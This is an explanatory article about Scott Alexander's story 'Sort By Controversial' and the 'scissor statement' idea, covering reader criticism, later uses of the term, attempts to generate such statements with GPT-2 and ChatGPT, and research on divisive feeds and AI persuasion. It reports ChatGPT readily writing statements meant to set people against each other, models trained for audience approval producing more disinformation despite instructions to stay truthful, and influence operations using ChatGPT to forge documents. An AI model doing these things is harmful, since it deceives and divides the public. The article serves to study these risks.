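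The MetaFilter commenter vogon_poet thought a real scissor statement would have to be like the dress "but for politics", without dividing people along existing ideological lines, and couldn't imagine one. Alexander avoids having to write one by giving readers only the narrator's hostile summary of the programming statement, so they naturally side with the narrator. Someone who tried to write one, in *real life sort by controversial*, spent an hour sharpening a single statement and found it "didn't get much sharper".

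### Do the disputes have reasons?

Commenters on *Sort By Controversial* most often complained that it overlooks the history behind real disputes. A commenter called kewb argued that Alexander attributes division to people processing certain sentences differently, when it comes from the events that gave those sentences their meaning. Kewb added that people still have to decide what is just, and can't do so if they regard every bitter argument as an inkblot test. Another commenter, medusa, said the escalation in the story was a remarkably good outline of what happened after they began pointing out sexism and racism at work.

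LizardBreath pointed out that the story's argument depends on the programming quarrel. Readers who think their views on Kavanaugh are well founded see competent programmers who feel just as sure but split for no apparent reason, which may lead them to wonder whether their own certainty is equally arbitrary. But Alexander made up the programmers, and LizardBreath found them unbelievable. Without them, nothing in the story suggests that people's views on Kavanaugh are arbitrary. This is a familiar problem with using fiction as evidence, and the objection seems right here.

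A user called value of information replied that the story doesn't imply people disagree for stupid or arbitrary reasons. The definition of a scissor statement, at least, doesn't imply this, because both sides can find the answer obvious even when one side is correct. Another commenter, mhum, gave the example of the claim, in 1863, that black people should be enslaved, which was monstrous and divided a country already at war. So you can't tell whether a statement is true from the fact that it is a scissor statement. The commenter ducky l'orange predicted that centrist pundits would use the idea to trivialise public outrage anyway.

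runcibleshaw thought Alexander had cause and effect backwards. People did not start disagreeing because Kaepernick knelt. They already disagreed, and Kaepernick gave them a convenient symbol. This is persuasive about every real dispute that the commenters discuss from the story, since all of them fall along old divisions. Only in the programming quarrel does a statement seem to create a division from nothing, and that one is invented. Still, two colleagues can disagree about the police for years without finding out, and a controversy that reveals the disagreement may leave them worse off than before.

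The narrator's theory of a hidden culprit is weaker still. eviemath summed it up as training a program on historical examples, finding that its output resembled them, and deducing a "secret shadowy cabal". That isn't quite fair to the narrator, because the real archive of 1.7 billion comments ends in May 2015, more than a year before Kaepernick knelt, and a network trained on it alone could not have copied that dispute. But a network that writes enough variations on old disputes will sometimes describe a future one, and similar disputes had already happened. An American basketball player was suspended in 1996 for refusing to stand for the anthem, and Clarence Thomas faced accusations of sexual harassment during his Supreme Court confirmation in 1991.

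### "The Toxoplasma of Rage"

Alexander had written a more careful version of the idea in "The Toxoplasma of Rage", a December 2014 essay on Slate Star Codex. In it he asks why activists so often become famous for their most doubtful cases. PETA, the animal rights group known for outrageous stunts, gets far more attention than Vegan Outreach, which campaigns politely for much the same thing. A disputed accusation of rape may get more coverage than one that nobody doubts.

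Part of his answer is that when everyone condemns a crime, there is little to argue about, and condemning it reveals nothing about a person's loyalties. Supporting someone whose story is in doubt is harder, so it shows more commitment. Opponents see a weak case and attack it, supporters defend it, and each response spreads the argument to more people. Alexander compares this to *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that passes between cats and rats and needs both to complete its life cycle. An argument can likewise thrive by passing between two groups that hate each other.

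People pass on what provokes them, and over time the most divisive examples crowd out the rest without anyone planning it. In "Sort By Controversial", a machine takes over this selection and tries to write the most divisive statement directly. The narrator's remark that controversy sells could also summarize the essay.

The essay also stands up better to the MetaFilter objections. It allows for real disagreements, with histories and reasons, and offers an explanation of why one incident becomes the symbol of a disagreement when a clearer one does not. runcibleshaw's account of Kaepernick fits that explanation. Another commenter, wildblueyonder, defended the story by retreating to a similar but weaker claim. In this version, a single post probably won't start a civil war, but some ways of framing an issue make people respond as members of a tribe, some of those framings also attract a lot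 of attention, and some systems have an incentive to find and amplify them. This is far more believable than a sentence that can wreck a company, but it gives up most of what makes scissor statements frightening.

Readers who enjoyed the story tended to treat the sentences as magic. Boing Boing grouped it with *Lexicon* and *Snow Crash*, novels in which language can take over people's minds, and called it a wonderful metaphor for politics built around engagement. On MetaFilter, reductiondesign objected that it gave language nearly supernatural powers, and MartinWisse accused Alexander of taking the idea from *Genocidal Organ*, a novel by the Japanese writer Project Itoh in which certain patterns of speech lead people to commit genocide.

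### An unreliable narrator

Several commenters thought the story was racist. mhum doubted that Alexander had ever met an Indian programmer working in the United States, since he could imagine one needing help with "true" and "false". kewb suspected the story was a trap, meant to make some readers take offence and others congratulate themselves on staying calm.

wildblueyonder answered that the narrator is not meant to be reliable. In this reading he is possibly racist, unwilling to examine the firing, and only beginning to notice how bad his own judgement is. runcibleshaw didn't think Alexander capable of creating such a character. The text gives wildblueyonder some support, because the narrator's theory about Shiri's English collapses as soon as David agrees with her. Alexander evidently meant readers to see that the narrator was wrong about that, whatever else he intended.

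If the narrator is unreliable, readers can't simply accept his claim of a conspiracy or his account of who was right about the code. Shiri and David told him that the company was already following the plan he found appalling. He says it wasn't, and nobody else describes the software. Opening the files would presumably have settled that point. David could have written the same story with the narrator in the wrong.

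Near the end, the narrator challenges readers who think they would know better than to fight over a scissor statement, asking, "How do you know you're not in the wrong?" Being certain doesn't help, since everyone in the office was certain. wildblueyonder went further and asked what happens if a person is correct, even provably so, and still does terrible damage by refusing to let the matter drop. Recognising a scissor statement would not settle whether that person should keep fighting, and it would have been a poor reason to stop fighting in 1863.

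The narrator responds by leaving, which the commenter wildblueyonder calls another way of succumbing. Leaving also makes sense only if he is right that someone is releasing the statements to do harm. Another commenter, gryftir, wonders whether that person is trying to inoculate the public instead.

wildblueyonder suggested that the narrator could have built a network to write statements that bring people together. He couldn't do it just by asking his existing network for the lowest controversy score. A post that everyone loves scores zero, but so does one that everyone hates, and so does one that nobody bothers to vote on.

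## Scissor statements in public debate and in tests with language models

Twelve weeks after the story appeared, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat used the term in *The Covington Scissor*, published on 22 January 2019, to describe a confrontation at the Lincoln Memorial on 18 January. A short video showed boys from Covington Catholic High School in Kentucky, some wearing Donald Trump's red campaign caps, face to face with Nathan Phillips, a Native American activist who was beating a drum. Many viewers thought the boys were mocking him. Longer recordings then showed Phillips walking up to the boys and a third group shouting insults at them, and many other viewers decided the boys were the victims.

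Douthat defined a scissor as a statement, idea or scenario "somehow perfectly calibrated to tear people apart". As in Alexander's story, people can't believe that anyone disagrees with them, and the conflict then escalates, but Douthat was describing an event that had not been generated by a network.

Covington is also an awkward example because the four programmers in the story all read the same words, whereas people arguing about Covington had often watched different footage. *Four Lessons From the Covington Kids Kerfuffle* (Sykes, 2019) took up the column a day later and added campus rape and gay wedding cakes to the story's own examples of Kaepernick and Kavanaugh. Sykes changed his mind more easily than people are supposed to with a scissor statement. He admitted to having tweeted indignantly after the first videos, but by the time of the article he thought the boys were probably just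 teenagers who had behaved well at some moments and badly at others, rather than brutes or heroes.

### From a weapon to any sore subject

Helen Lewis used the term in The Atlantic in August 2020, in an article about "Karen", internet slang for a certain kind of entitled white woman. A year later, Bonnie Kristian included it among three ideas for understanding online arguments in The Week's *3 ways social media pulls us into dumb and dangerous debates*. Kristian thought a scissor worked by making people unable to imagine how anyone with different experiences and principles could reach a different conclusion. Her one complaint was that the idea might be too strict. She wanted a word for milder cases, like the phrase "Imagine thinking...", which people attach to opinions on ordinary questions such as whether to expand the welfare state.

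Kristian paired the idea of the scissor statement with the "take trap", a term from the writer Samuel D. James. Someone in the trap sees friends and favourite commentators discussing an issue, reads a little about it, and posts an opinion mainly because silence would look bad. This helps explain why people fought about Covington when most of them had no decision to make. The story doesn't cover that case, because its programmers argue over how to build their software, which they have to decide.

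The term "scissor statement" came to cover milder cases as well, because nobody adopted a separate word for them. Gizmodo's *Scissor Statements* treats them as a rage-baiting technique that anyone can use, and gives the example of a proposal to tax attractiveness to fight oppression. The proposal is meant to seem ridiculous to one audience and at least worth considering to the other, but it would make a poor scissor statement because nearly everyone would find it ridiculous, including most people who worry about oppression. LessWrong's entry on *scissors statements* already used the term loosely, and *scissors statements for president*, also on LessWrong, extends it to presidential politics. It suggests that people on the other side may see something that you and almost everyone you talk to can't. A commenter called this a very bitter pill to swallow, because people's attention slides away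 from ideas that feel bad before they have considered them.

By 2025 some users of the term had turned against it. In *Culture War Roundup for the week of September 15, 2025* (2025), a thread on the forum The Motte, a commenter objected that the divisions usually exist before the statement that reveals them. The commenter preferred "duck call", meaning a taunt that mainly the enemy hears and that tempts them into the open. One example is "It's okay to be white". Most people would agree with the sentence out of context, but it provokes because of who says it and why. Another is the rumour that the man accused of killing the conservative activist Charlie Kirk belonged to a particular far-right group. Anyone who rebuts it has to show some familiarity with the group, and opponents can then sneer at them for that.

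The term "duck call" fits many real disputes better than "scissor statement" does. A duck call relies on a conflict already under way, and it can work even if nobody disagrees about whether the words are true. MetaFilter readers had made the first of these points about Kaepernick in 2019. Calling every sore subject a scissor statement hides the difference and makes the existence of sore subjects seem to show that Alexander's weapon is possible.

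### Two attempts to build the network

In 2019 a Reddit user called ratroj tried to build the network with the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had announced that February. ratroj trained it further on the top controversial comments from a series of culture war threads. Most of the output was grammatical but made no sense. One passage broke down a group of students by gender, using overlapping categories and percentages above 100. The output also included made-up web addresses, including one that fooled a reader. Another reader thought a human, perhaps a drunk one, could have written the last sample.

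Gwern diagnosed overfitting, which happens when a network memorises the quirks of a small sample instead of learning a general pattern. GPT-2 needed many megabytes of text, and another commenter guessed that ratroj had used far fewer than a thousand comments. Gwern pointed to a public database of Reddit comments. For February 2019 alone, it contained 82,168 comments marked controversial from r/politics, the site's main forum for American politics.

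More training text would have made the output more fluent but would not have fixed the design. The story's network learns to predict controversy and then runs in reverse, whereas ratroj's model only learned to imitate controversial comments. The available code had no way to show it uncontroversial comments as examples to avoid. Reddit also withheld the separate counts of upvotes and downvotes and supplied only a yes-or-no mark, so no one could calculate the controversy score from the public database, and a fictional company relying on it would have had the same problem.

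Gwern proposed gathering comments from forums across the political spectrum and keeping those with vote totals above 20 or below minus 20, reasoning that they had either pleased their own side or enraged the other. That would have produced better flamebait, but a scissor statement has to do both at once, and a single comment usually doesn't. The data had also lost some of its most inflammatory material. Two of the 20 comments in Gwern's sample had already been deleted or removed.

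The 2024 attempt in *real life sort by controversial* needed no training. A LessWrong user checked that the free version of ChatGPT knew Alexander's story, then asked it for scissor statements, including some aimed at LessWrong readers. ChatGPT's definition stressed maximum disagreement and, like Douthat's, used the phrase "perfectly calibrated".

The statements were fluent but mostly dull. They combined one side's position in a well-known quarrel with an accusation that the other side was lazy or reckless. Commenters noticed that the provocation came from the insults and that the positions were familiar. One reader already agreed with most of the statements meant for LessWrong, apart from their tone. Another suggested that the question of whether conscious experience has some special inner quality comes closer to a scissor statement, since each side finds its own answer obvious, though hardly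 anybody hates people for disagreeing about it.

Some commenters blamed the way companies train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and training it to produce the kind they prefer may favour stereotypes that raters recognise at once. Others were more troubled that ChatGPT had helped so readily. It would refuse to explain how to build a bomb, yet it agreed to write something whose stated purpose was to set people against each other. One commenter concluded that such training stops only the specific harms that trainers have thought of. That criticism is fair even though the statements were feeble, because their feebleness was not why ChatGPT agreed to write them.

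Neither attempt tested whether scissor statements are possible. A proper test would measure how people felt about each other after arguing over the statements. Nobody in either discussion ran such a test, and there are good ethical reasons not to.

### What a feed rewards

Researchers have tested several parts of the story separately. The narrator's remark that controversy sells has good support. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group Animosity Drives Engagement on Social Media*, examined about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts from American news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word about the opposing political side raised the odds of a post being shared by about 67 per cent. But a politician who attacks the other party mostly pleases followers who already agree, so the post can spread widely without dividing the people who see it.

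In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied how a ranking system affects which divisive posts people see. In February 2023 they collected tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for about 800 users, along with the tweets those users would have seen in chronological order. Among the political tweets, 62 per cent of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38 per cent. Users said the political tweets the algorithm selected made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer those tweets to the chronological ones.

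Twitter's algorithm predicted clicks, replies and shares, and it promoted angry posts without being programmed to. This supports the idea that a company could promote division while pursuing something else. But the chronological feed already contained angry posts, and the algorithm could only choose among posts people had written.

In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested whether such posts change how people feel. They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 American election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, then moved those posts down the feed for some people and up for others. Over ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts warmed to the opposing party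 by a little over two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more cooled by a similar amount.

The researchers compare that shift to about three years of change in the United States as a whole. It is the best evidence here that exposure causes hostility, because people were randomly assigned what they saw. A shift of two points could matter across a country, but it is tiny compared with the effect in the story, in which one sentence turns colleagues into enemies within a day.

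### Models that learn from an audience

The fictional company wants better advertisements and ends up with something much worse. Batu El and James Zou (2025) looked for a similar effect in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title refers to Moloch, Alexander's name in a 2014 essay for competition that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou had language models compete to sell products, win elections and attract attention on social media, and trained them on the approach that won over the audience. In the best-known results, a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

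These percentages are increases over each model's starting rate, so a very large increase can begin from a low rate. Another language model simulated the audiences by playing a range of characters, so the study can't show how real people would react. It does show that training for approval can produce behaviour that nobody requested. But the models learned to mislead to win people over, and had no reason to look for sentences that would divide an audience evenly.

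Ordinary use of language models may push in a similar direction without any competition. *Stance Drift* (2026) tested how well nine models preserve a person's stance when they handle the person's message, using 112 propositions. The models preserved the original stance between 44 and 69 per cent of the time. All nine made it more extreme more often than they softened it. The gap was widest for GPT-5.4, which made 32.8 per cent of stances more extreme and 0.2 per cent more moderate. Some models had a different fault. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, reversed the stance 18 per cent of the time. If many people let such models write for them, their arguments could sound more extreme than their views. That might cause more quarrels, but extreme statements also tend to lose people in the middle, and a statement needs some of those people on its side to split opinion evenly.

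*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) looks for such an effect on Reddit, using nearly 6.9 million comments from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Relative to a comparison group, liberal-leaning users moved 0.0030 to the left and conservative-leaning users moved 0.0026 to the right. Each shift is less than a tenth of the standard deviation, a measure of spread, which is 0.035 on this scale.

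In the comparison group, both liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning authors drifted 0.0029 towards the centre after November, while authors in the treatment group hardly moved. The estimated polarization therefore comes almost entirely from the comparison group's moderation, and it is only as reliable as the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed alike. The other half of the title is harder to reconcile with the idea that the story is coming true, because the feelings expressed became more moderate while the positions moved apart. A scissor statement needs people to hate each other as well as disagree.

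### Propaganda and persuasion

The narrator suspects that somebody is releasing scissor statements on purpose, and people have tried something similar by hand. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, paid staff to pose as Americans online. In May 2016 two of its Facebook pages promoted opposing rallies outside the same Islamic centre in Houston, and people turned up to both. In September 2017 Senator James Lankford said that Russian accounts were pushing hashtags on both sides of the national anthem dispute that Kaepernick had started. So the narrator is right that outsiders stirred up that quarrel, although they joined about a year after it began.

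It is much less clear that the Russian posts achieved anything. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues matched a survey of American Twitter users to the Russian posts that could have appeared in their feeds during the 2016 campaign. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and most of them were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

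Later campaigns have used language models. "OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT" (The Record, October 2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Its operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. Its AI-written comments on social media, the part most like the story, seem to have attracted little attention.

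Both operations borrowed credibility from trusted sources. A forged document persuades people that something false happened, and its readers may all react the same way. A scissor statement needs no forgery and no trusted source. OpenAI can report only on the campaigns it catches using its products, so a more effective one might have gone unnoticed, but the known cases look like traditional propaganda that took less work to write.

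People who write about the risks of AI persuasion have mostly worried about something other than scissor statements. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, argued that AI built to change minds could do lasting damage to a society's ability to reason together, well before any machine was generally intelligent or had goals of its own. Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI Persuasion*, thought powerful persuasion was worth studying but was unsure whether to call it a separate danger. Neither argument depends on scissor statements being possible. A persuader wants people to agree with whoever controls the tool, so a statement that drives half of them away would be a failure.

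Experiments on persuasion bear on whether training can make a model's words much more powerful, which is one step of the story. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions about how to persuade by up to 27 per cent. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the more persuasive ones tended to be less accurate. These gains are substantial, but they came from whole conversations full of claims, and the researchers found no single sentence with extraordinary power to persuade.

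### Writing for agreement

Researchers have made more progress on the opposite machine, one that writes statements people can agree on. A MetaFilter commenter had wished the narrator would build one. Michiel Bakker, Martin Chadwick and colleagues (2022) described an early version in *Fine-tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences*. Small groups of people wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) then drafted statements that the whole group might accept. A second model, trained on people's ratings, predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, and the system picked the draft with the highest predicted support across the group.

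Bakker's system predicts each person's approval, so unlike Reddit's controversy score, it can tell shared agreement from shared dislike. People preferred its statements to the best opinions written by group members more than 65 per cent of the time. Of its candidate statements, 65.6 per cent were less divisive than the group's starting positions. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to object, so the model wasn't succeeding merely by writing bland statements.

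Several of the same researchers later built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion could lead people to agreement. Michael Henry Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. This time people also criticised the machine's first statement, and the machine revised it. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

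Participants had also volunteered to look for common ground, unlike people in the middle of an online fight. Agreement is harder to get on X, where users write Community Notes to correct misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, and most proposed notes never appear. Since July 2025 X has also let AI programs draft notes. People still do the rating, so the programs can learn from the ratings which sentences both sides will accept.
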